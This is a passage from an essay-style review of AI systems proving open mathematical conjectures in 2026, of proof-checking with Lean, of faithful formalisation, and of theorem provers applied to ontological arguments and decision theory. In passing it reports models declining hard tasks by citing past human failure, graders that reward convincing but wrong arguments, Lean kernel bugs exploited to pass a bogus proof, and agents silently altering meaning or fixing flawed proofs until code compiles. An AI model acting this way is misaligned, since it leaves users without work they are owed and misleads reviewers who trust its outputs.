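Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes one such search. A graph is a set of dots with lines between them. In the 1970s, several mathematicians conjectured that every graph has a set of loops that together run along each line exactly twice, unless the graph has a line that is the only connection between two of its parts. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proved this in 2026. Its instructions were to divide the work among up to 64 parallel agents, since models that communicate with each other produce fewer false proofs. They also set a minimum of eight hours before it could give up, because models often decline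 such tasks by pointing out that people have failed at them.

Making many attempts pays off only if someone can pick out the successful one. Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof. The chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

With a checker that accepts every correct proof and rejects every faulty one, a 1% success rate is therefore enough to solve the problem nearly every time. But suppose that the checker also lets through 5% of the faulty proofs. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is then

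0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

About five in six of the accepted proofs are wrong, and making more attempts does not improve that proportion.

Training depends on checking in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A proof assistant can grade a huge number of proofs quickly, and fluent writing doesn't affect the grade. If the grader is a person, or another model that judges how convincing an argument looks, grading is slower or less reliable, and the model may learn to write convincing but wrong arguments.

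Some systems check their results as they search. In AlphaProof Nexus, which George Tsoukalas and colleagues described in May 2026, language models propose proof strategies and Lean checks each step. According to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026), AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of the many open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write programs that construct mathematical objects, scores the objects, and has the model improve the best programs.

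Checking a proof by computer takes little effort compared with months of expert reading, but it can require a lot of computing power and is not infallible. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recounts an attempt to check a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic, another AI company. An ordinary computer ran out of memory, and the check needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a "soundness bug", a flaw that could let a false proof through, which is a reason to run more than one checker on an important result.

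### How often models succeed

A list of solved problems says little about a system's ability unless one also knows how many problems it tried.

| Effort | Problems tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67 | beat the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 |
| First Proof, February 2026 | 10 | OpenAI credited with 5 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | about 500, according to a rumour | 10 solved |
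| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 solved or advanced |

In the largest and best-documented effort, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9.3% including partial results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The model therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or just under 6% of those it was given.

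The solved problems were hard, and they include 90 from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put its cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000. At that price, a company can afford to fail on nineteen out of twenty problems if it can tell which proofs are good.

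About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error, and Xena notes that none of the three had Lean code. Another fourteen proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal in frontier mathematics. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not even state the main theorem. One paper, for example, proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

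Success rates also depend on who chooses the problems. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, far above the October figure. In August 2026, it published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main results for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it formalised the arguments in Lean. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not revealed how many other problems it had tried. A month later, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour, on a social network for mathematicians, that the number was about 500. If so, the success rate was about 2%.

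The number of solved problems rose quickly after that. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August and that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September. The October release came two weeks later.

First Proof avoided selective reporting by fixing its problems in advance. Eleven mathematicians took ten unpublished problems from their own research and challenged AI systems to solve them (Harvey, *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, 2026). OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten. Grading was still laborious, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the problems require complete arguments in specialised fields and that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

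Hints made the results harder to interpret. The rules barred human mathematical input, but OpenAI produced its entry during a week in which its models worked with "expert feedback". Several other entries seem to have come from long conversations that mathematicians checked along the way. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helped set up the test, asked how anyone could tell the human contribution from the machine's. Even a very short hint can matter a great deal. An expert who tells a model that one approach is hopeless and another is promising has supplied the judgment about where to look and left the model a much smaller search. For a second round, the organisers tested and graded four systems themselves: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three that academic teams had built around publicly available models.

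### Proving a fixed statement

The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous statement that AI has helped to prove. It concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum

1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

to complex numbers s. The points where the function equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from a set that mathematicians understand well, all of these zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that they all lie on the centre line of the strip, where the real part is 1/2.

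In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a research version of its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had improved a related result in the attempt. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised this to 67.2%.

One of OpenAI's October papers then proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so the result rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Earlier mathematicians had ruled them out only in a thin region that narrows farther along the strip. The new result implies that the number of primes below x differs from the prediction by at most about x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would reduce this limit to about x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, the first limit is around 100 trillion and the second around 100 million.

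On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional paper. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that they had run several proof checkers on the code and that every step was valid. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that such a check is far more stringent than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing.

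Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a decisive suggestion near the end. So we can't infer from this result what Claude would have done without an expert choosing the direction.

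Riemann had stated the problem 167 years earlier, and it was already clear what would count as solving it. Nearly everything in the October release also addressed a problem that was already clearly stated. The August bound is a partial exception, because Claude found it while trying to prove something else, but mathematicians had been improving that bound for decades.

### Building something new

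Disproving a conjecture often requires inventing an object that violates it. Of the 372 October results, 78 (21%) are counterexamples. A later and more striking case is the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that you can get from any corner of a solid with flat faces and no dents to any other by walking along at most n − d edges, where n is the number of faces and d is the number of dimensions. For example, a cube has n = 6 and d = 3, and its most distant corners are n − d = 3 edges apart. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos refuted the conjecture in 2010 by constructing a shape that needs 1.05(n − d) edges. Researchers then asked whether some polynomial in n and d, such as n²d, is always enough, and disagreed about what the answer would be.

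A single shape was enough to refute Hirsch's original conjecture, but it could not refute the polynomial version, because any single shape satisfies a large enough polynomial bound. A disproof needs a family of shapes whose distances eventually outgrow every polynomial. OpenAI's model found such a family in November 2026. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Lean has checked the proof, and that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do or how much its researchers steered the work. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026), written by a leading expert, places the result among major AI-driven advances "in all areas of mathematics".

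The model also constructed an algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best solution under a set of linear constraints. OpenAI released it together with the Hirsch result. The number of arithmetic steps it takes does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. According to Huiberts, the two results address the two big open problems in optimisation. NEWSru.co.il's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении четырехмерного аналога гипотезы Пуанкаре с помощью ИИ* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also refuted the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December. The conjecture held that every smooth four-dimensional shape that can be matched point for point with a sphere without tearing can also be matched without creases.

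These results take more invention than filling in the steps of a proof, because somebody has to think of the object. But the conjecture specifies what the object must do. A family of shapes either grows faster than every polynomial or it doesn't, so readers can't object that it is the wrong kind of counterexample.

The construction of quantum Yang–Mills theory was different. Yang–Mills theories describe forces such as the one that holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists use them all the time, but nobody had proved that the quantum version exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof for the "pure" theory, which leaves out matter. (The Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills theory also asks for a proof about the masses that the theory allows, which this result does not supply.)

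A theorem of this sort has the form "there is an object with properties P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on". Lean can confirm that an object has the listed properties, but not that these properties are the right ones. If someone wanted a prime number but specified only "an odd number greater than 1", a correct proof could produce 9, which is not prime.

A committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, set out to determine whether the object OpenAI had constructed was quantum Yang–Mills theory. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer can settle whether the proof is valid. The hard question for the committee was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing OpenAI's definitions with the standard ones in physics and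 mathematics. They found that the formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the object was Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's construction passed.

This is the closest AI's work in mathematics has come to a conceptual problem, one that people have to settle mainly by argument. OpenAI's model supplied the object, and the committee supplied part of the standard for judging it. The committee could do this without choosing between rival conceptions of a Yang–Mills theory, each with its own tests, because physicists already agree about much of what such a theory has to be like.

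### Known methods and new ideas

One reading of these successes is that models mostly extend methods people had already developed. The proof about loops in graphs fits this reading well. Scientific American reports that it needed surprisingly few new ideas and got a bit more out of methods that others had tried. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, suggests that such problems stay open because experts and students spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so nobody finds the easy solution.

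AlphaEvolve's improvements were small, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who worked with it, thinks an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of them in a few months. OpenAI's Yang–Mills construction builds on earlier human work, and Douglas and colleagues complain that this work is not properly credited.

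Human groundwork also preceded the result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In 2013, Hou and Luo used computer simulations to find a scenario in which a closely related set of equations might break down, as Quanta Magazine recounts. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations by proving that they can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours among mathematicians about where the proof came from, and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations.

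A model can also rediscover a solution that is already in print. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI researchers faced a backlash in October 2025 after celebrating mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5. The model had found its supposed solutions to Erdős problems in the literature. In 2026, a later OpenAI model, not trained specifically for mathematics, did resolve an open Erdős problem about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

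On the second reading, the proofs contain ideas that experts can learn from. The best testimony comes from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is intractable to find approximate solutions even slightly better than those a standard method gives. OpenAI's October release included a proof of it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Moshkovitz's first impressions. She found the proof so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and many of its citations were irrelevant. But it also used "a completely new bizarre code", with a recursive construction unlike the codes known to researchers in the field. She concluded that there was a lot to learn from the proof.

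Other proofs in the release also departed from what experts expected. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007 whether a quantum computer with access to a suitable classical source of information could efficiently carry out any operation on its data. Most researchers expected the answer to be no, but OpenAI's model proved that it is yes. Another paper concerns whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. Mathematicians had already settled the question for whole numbers. They had been trying to extend that result to fractions by defining the whole numbers within the fractions in a particular way, but nobody had found such a definition. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof doesn't need one.

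Finding that two familiar methods fit together can be an important discovery, even if a model makes it partly because it can try far more combinations than a person can. The October paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But the number theorist Frank Calegari called the result one that "no one ever imagined would be proved" without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through the argument and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". Four other papers in the release cite the October paper.

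The solved problems are also a skewed sample. A model can be expected to solve problems that known methods can handle first, so a list of its successes will tend to make its methods look conventional. The list also omits the roughly 3,600 problems on which the October model made no publishable progress. Studying those failures could show whether the problems needed new concepts or only longer proofs. OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results, although its independent advisory group had called for the release of all the prompts and reasoning.

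It is too early to judge the originality of many proofs because people do not understand them yet. When the October papers appeared, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. Alpöge's attempt to produce a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true and can build on it, but they cannot yet explain why it is true. An argument for one-boxing that nobody could follow would be much less useful, since its purpose is to give people a reason to change their minds.

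### Problems without agreed statements

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2026 that AI agents excel where progress is easy to verify but show worse judgment than experts on other work. The mathematical results fit this pattern. Models did the proving, but people chose nearly all of the problems. Alpöge also chose where to look for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Yang–Mills committee decided what the construction had to satisfy. In most of these cases nobody asked the models to choose, so the successes are weak evidence about their judgment and don't show that they would have chosen badly.

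Philosophers also noticed the October release. In *Those OpenAI Math Results*, Weinberg (2026), who edits the philosophy news site Daily Nous, considers the reply that AI will not solve philosophy's problems because nobody can. He thinks this is too pessimistic, because philosophy includes solvable questions such as whether an argument is valid, what a belief implies, or whether a principle is compatible with a particular judgment. He expects future AI to answer many of these. He also argues that most of the solutions philosophers offer are conditional, meaning that they describe what follows from certain assumptions.

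Decision theory has many questions of this kind, such as whether a bargaining solution satisfies a given list of axioms. New decision problems are also a promising target. For example, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who gets causal decision theorists to lose money voluntarily, and this result can be checked, much like a counterexample in geometry. A model could propose thousands of decision problems, and a program could calculate what each theory recommends and what its followers would win or lose. People would still have to decide which of the surviving cases count against a theory and which are merely strange.

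Definitions are harder. Suppose a model searches for a definition of "what would happen if" that passes a list of tests. The search will favour something like FDT if the list requires an exact copy's choice to vary with the agent's own, and CDT if it requires the copy's choice to stay fixed. A proof assistant could confirm that either definition passes its tests, but the dispute between the two theories is about which list to use.

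## Theorem provers applied to philosophical arguments

Philosophers were running their own arguments through theorem provers before language models could write proofs. A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of a given conclusion from given premises, while a proof assistant checks a proof that somebody has already written, though many systems do both. Two of the best-documented cases concern the existence of God, but they show which parts of the work on a philosophical argument a machine can do. Researchers have since formalised some results in decision theory too.

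### From an argument to a checked proof

Anselm of Canterbury argued in the eleventh century that God is the thing than which nothing greater can be conceived. If that thing did not exist, one could conceive of something greater, so it must exist. Checking an argument like this by machine takes five steps:

| Step | In Anselm's argument | What a machine can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Choose primitive notions | "conceivable", "greater than", "exists" | nothing |
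| Define terms | "God" means the conceivable thing such that nothing greater is conceivable | that the definition is well formed |
| State axioms | if that thing did not exist, something greater would be conceivable | sometimes, whether the axioms contradict each other |
| Prove | derive that the thing exists | that every step follows |
| Interpret | decide whether this is a reason to believe in God | nothing |

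A model finder is a program that tests axioms for contradictions by trying to construct a small imaginary world in which they all hold. If it succeeds, the axioms are consistent, though they may still be false.

Theorem provers give their strongest guarantee about the proof itself. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person, a search program or a language model found it. Readers only have to trust the kernel, but that became harder in 2026 as AI models got good at finding bugs in it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a bogus proof that exploits one such bug. The developers have since patched it.

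Lean now comes with four additional kernels to make proofs easier to recheck (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under the close supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner, and proved that any set of axioms and theorems con-leche accepts is consistent. Some trust is still necessary, because this proof assumes that set theory is consistent and was checked by the official kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) recounts that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

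### Anselm's argument with one premise

In 1991, the philosophers Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta reconstructed Anselm's argument with three premises. ("There is" covers things that may not exist, since existence is one of the properties under discussion.)

- **Premise 1:** There is a conceivable thing such that nothing greater is conceivable.
- **Connectedness:** Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.
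- **Premise 2:** If the conceivable thing such that nothing greater is conceivable does not exist, then something greater than it is conceivable.

Premise 1 and connectedness justify the word "the" in Premise 2, because they guarantee that exactly one thing fits the description.

Oppenheimer and Zalta later gave the argument to a theorem prover called Prover9. *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011) reports that Prover9 found a proof that needs only Premise 2. The simplified argument that they drew from it runs as follows:

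1. Suppose that the thing in question does not exist. By Premise 2, something conceivable is greater than it. Call this h.
2. In the logic that Oppenheimer and Zalta use, a simple statement about "the F" is true only if exactly one thing is F. Since "h is greater than the thing" is true, something fits the description.
3. By that description, nothing conceivable is greater than it. This contradicts step 1, so the thing exists.

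The argument is valid but seems unlikely to persuade anyone. Steps 2 and 3 show that the second half of Premise 2 can never be true. The premise therefore means that if the thing does not exist, something impossible is the case, which is equivalent to saying that it exists. Anyone who doubts the conclusion has as much reason to doubt the premise. Oppenheimer and Zalta themselves rejected the new argument, though they thought its single premise made it easier to see what was at issue.

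Oppenheimer and Zalta later found that they had mistranslated their own reconstruction of the ontological argument. Prover9's language has no equivalent of "the", so they had to paraphrase it. *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* (2017) explains that they had used one formula for two different claims: that there is such a thing as the F, and that the F has some property. This made the proof too easy. With a better translation, Prover9 needs all three premises. The simplified argument is still valid, but it is not the proof that Prover9 found.

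The two versions differ over what Premise 2 means if nothing fits the description. In the simplified argument, "something is greater than it" is false in that case. In the corrected translation, Premise 2 is about whatever fits the description, so it is trivially true if nothing does, and Premise 1 is needed to establish that something does. The number of premises Anselm needs therefore depends on how one reads "the". Prover9 can derive the consequences of each reading but can't determine which one Anselm meant.

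### A contradiction in Gödel's axioms

The logician Kurt Gödel wrote a more elaborate ontological argument around 1970, using the logic of necessity and possibility. Its axioms contradict each other, so every statement follows from them, including that God does not exist. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel’s Ontological Argument* that in 2013 a theorem prover called Leo-II automatically discovered this contradiction, which nobody had noticed in the roughly forty years since the manuscript appeared.

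The trouble comes from Gödel's definition of an essence. He defined an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily entails every property the thing has, but he forgot to require that the thing have that property.

1. Consider the property of being different from oneself. Nothing can have it, so it is trivially true that anything with this property would have every other property as well. By Gödel's definition, it is an essence of everything.
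2. Gödel says that a thing exists necessarily if each of its essences must have an instance. Being different from oneself never has an instance, so nothing can exist necessarily.
3. Gödel's other axioms imply that something could exist necessarily.

Leo-II did not present the contradiction this clearly. According to Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, understanding and verifying its output was a time-consuming task.

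Logicians disagree about how much the discovery matters. In a mailing-list discussion, Timothy Chow called the inconsistency a "minor, fixable bug", and Benzmüller (2022), in *Odifreddi*, replied that as far as he knew nobody had found it before Leo-II did. Both claims can be true. The logician Dana Scott had produced a variant of the argument that defines essence slightly differently and does not have the inconsistency. *Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* recounts that Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo checked Scott's variant by machine in 2014.

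Another awkward consequence of Scott's axioms is modal collapse, which means that everything true is necessarily true, so nothing could have happened differently. Some philosophers would say this refutes the axioms, but someone who already thinks everything happens by necessity could accept it. Benzmüller and his colleagues also checked variants by other philosophers that avoid modal collapse, and used computers to find simpler ones. In *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, Benzmüller leaves it to theologians and philosophers to investigate the new variants.

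### Decision theory in proof assistants

Expected utility theory was an obvious candidate for formalisation because its central result is already a theorem. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms, she acts as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Parsert and Kaliszyk's *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018) proves this in the proof assistant Isabelle, along with the converse, that anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms.

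The most controversial axiom is independence. Write p ≽ q for "the agent likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q". Parsert's *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem* states independence as

p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r

for all lotteries p, q and r and every α above 0 and up to 1. In words, mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change which one the agent prefers.

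More recent work uses Lean, including Duclaux and colleagues' result on mirror-image programs. *Geometric Formalization of First-Order Stochastic Dominance in N Dimensions* (2025) formalises a way of ranking lotteries that requires little knowledge of the agent's utilities. Li's *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalises von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but one of the axioms is wrong as printed in both the text and the Lean code.

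That axiom is continuity, which normally requires that if an agent prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture is worse. Li's version also applies when the agent merely likes p *at least as much* as q, so we can let q be p itself. Let p be a certain $100 and r be nothing. The axiom then requires that the agent prefer some gamble between $100 and nothing to a certain $100, but independence implies that she prefers the certain $100 to every such gamble. The same contradiction arises whenever an agent prefers one lottery to another, so only an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy Li's axioms.

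The theorem is true of this indifferent agent, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same value represents her preferences. Lean can therefore accept the proof, even though the theorem establishes nothing about agents who prefer some outcomes to others. Requiring strict preferences in the axiom would fix this problem.

Even a flawless version of the theorem does not determine the right choice in Newcomb's problem, because it takes the probabilities in each lottery as given. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an evidential theorist treats one-boxing as a lottery with a 99% chance of $1,000,000. A causal theorist instead sets that chance equal to her present confidence that the box is full. Both can satisfy every axiom while disagreeing about which lottery one-boxing is.

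### Cooperation by proof

A result about the prisoner's dilemma is closer to the disputed questions. Suppose that each player is a program that can read the other's source code before choosing. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against a copy that differs only by an irrelevant comment. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

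*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

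It is less obvious what two FairBots do against each other. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look stable. Löb's theorem, which is also behind the five-and-ten problem, determines which one occurs. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates", and write □ for "Peano arithmetic proves that".

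1. The second program cooperates if there is a proof that the first does, so □A → B. Likewise, □B → A. Peano arithmetic can prove both statements from the source code.
2. If there is a proof of "A and B", there is also a proof of each half. So □(A and B) implies □A and □B.
3. By step 1, □A and □B together imply A and B. Peano arithmetic has therefore proved □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, it also proves "A and B".
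5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

The proof works even if the programs are written in different programming languages and search for proofs in different formal systems, provided that the systems have enough in common. The length-limited version of Löb's theorem extends the result to actual programs, which can't search through infinitely many proofs.

A machine can check all five steps, and Barasz and colleagues also wrote a program that confirmed their results. The theorem's implications for rational agents depend on choices made before the proof, above all the decision to represent one player's knowledge of the other as a proof in Peano arithmetic.

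Small changes to this representation matter a great deal. Suppose a more trusting program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Let D be the sentence "two copies of this program defect against each other". If there is a proof of D, each copy finds it and defects, so □D → D. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves D, and the two programs defect. Barasz and colleagues remark that FairBots cooperate because they need a proof in order to cooperate. Few people would guess that the friendlier-sounding rule leads to mutual defection, and two people who each resolved to cooperate unless they knew the other would defect would probably not be bound to betray each other.

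Ordinary knowledge also differs from provability. People take for granted that whatever they know is true, but by Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Knowledge of other people is also usually uncertain. Someone who is 95% confident that her partner will cooperate has no proof of it, so she would defect under FairBot's rule. Barasz and colleagues leave open what happens when programs reason with probabilities. They also call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial, and they answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results mean that intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

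The result doesn't decide between causal and evidential decision theory either. A causal theorist who has to submit a program can choose FairBot without giving up her theory, because the opponent will read the program and respond to it, so her choice has a causal effect on what the opponent does. Her choice has no such effect in the dilemma against a copy in another room, so she still defects there.

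FairBot also isn't clearly the best program, because it cooperates with a program that always cooperates even though it would gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. They defend exploiting unconditional cooperators with a deliberately silly example. A cold virus could mutate and make you much sicker but almost certainly won't, so you can describe it as cooperating with you. You still wouldn't feel obliged to infect your friends in return.

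No program does best against every possible opponent, since for any program one can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker definition of "optimal" that would be neither trivial nor impossible to satisfy, and did not find one.

### Faithful formalisation

A formalisation is *faithful* if it means the same as the informal statement it replaces. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates two unfaithful formalisations of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as the numbers from 0 to 1, endpoints included) reaches a maximum. One Lean version is false because it omits the condition that the set has at least one member. Another says that for every point y in the set there is a point x where the function is at least as high as at y, which is trivially true because x can be y. Trying to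 prove the first version would expose the mistake, but the second can be proved, so its mistake could go unnoticed.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Beyond Compilation*. They had AI systems translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled (Lean could read it as a well-formed statement) and two language models judged it faithful. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% were accepted. Human reviewers confirmed that at least 23.8% of all its translations compiled but were wrong.

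One of these errors concerned a set of square matrices that contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each. The textbook says such a set must contain the identity matrix. But Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets the formal conditions, and the translated statement is false.

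When the agent had no other tools, showing it Lean's error messages raised the number of accepted translations from 45 to 127, but also raised the number that compiled but failed the judges' test from 9 to 76. The agent kept revising its code until it compiled, and often changed the meaning in doing so.

Newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt per statement and no tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% of the translations from each. AI models then looked more closely at the 54 translations that compiled but were rejected, and found only 4 wrong, so most of these rejections were the judge's errors. However, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

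*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses a test that relies less on a judge. If a problem has only one correct answer but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the translation must be wrong. This test flagged 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol translated. It can't detect errors that leave only one provable answer, so the true error rate may be higher.

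Translating a whole argument is harder than translating a statement, because a model can replace a bad argument with a good one without saying so. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true claim about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, with a proof that factorised it incorrectly as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation would conclude that the original proof was sound.

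Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. For example, one estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives, while the Lean code uses five and proves a weaker result by a different method. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The Lean code proves the theorem but doesn't verify the written argument.

*LeanSide* (2026) measures this tendency in a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had distorted 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones, even though it was instructed to preserve mistakes. A common cause was that an incorrect step would not compile until the system corrected it. A tool like this is least reliable on arguments with hidden flaws, where a philosopher would most want its help.

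Some failures involve the same problem that Oppenheimer and Zalta had with "the". Bastounis and colleagues consider a textbook that defines n as the least number for which a certain equation has no solution, without proving that such a number exists. Lean's function for finding the least member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so a translation can compile and support proofs about n even if there is no such number. Bastounis and colleagues show that no algorithm can always detect this problem.

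Better auditing reduces these errors. *Fyan* (2026) describes a structured audit that caught mistakes in the scope of words such as "every" and "some" that a single overall reading missed. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) argues that human auditing can't be eliminated, because no automatic test can establish that a definition captures what someone meant. In spring 2026, for example, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books and could not find a single accurately formalised statement.

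All of these measurements depend on experts knowing what the original statement means. In mathematics they usually do, and many of the definitions are already in Mathlib, which Xena describes as carefully checked by human experts. Decision theory has no comparable library for words such as "option", "depends" and "would". For example, "choose the act that would leave you best off" could be translated as maximising the evidential quantity V or the causal quantity U. Both translations compile, but an evidential and a causal theorist would disagree about which is faithful.

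### Strohmaier's case for decision theory

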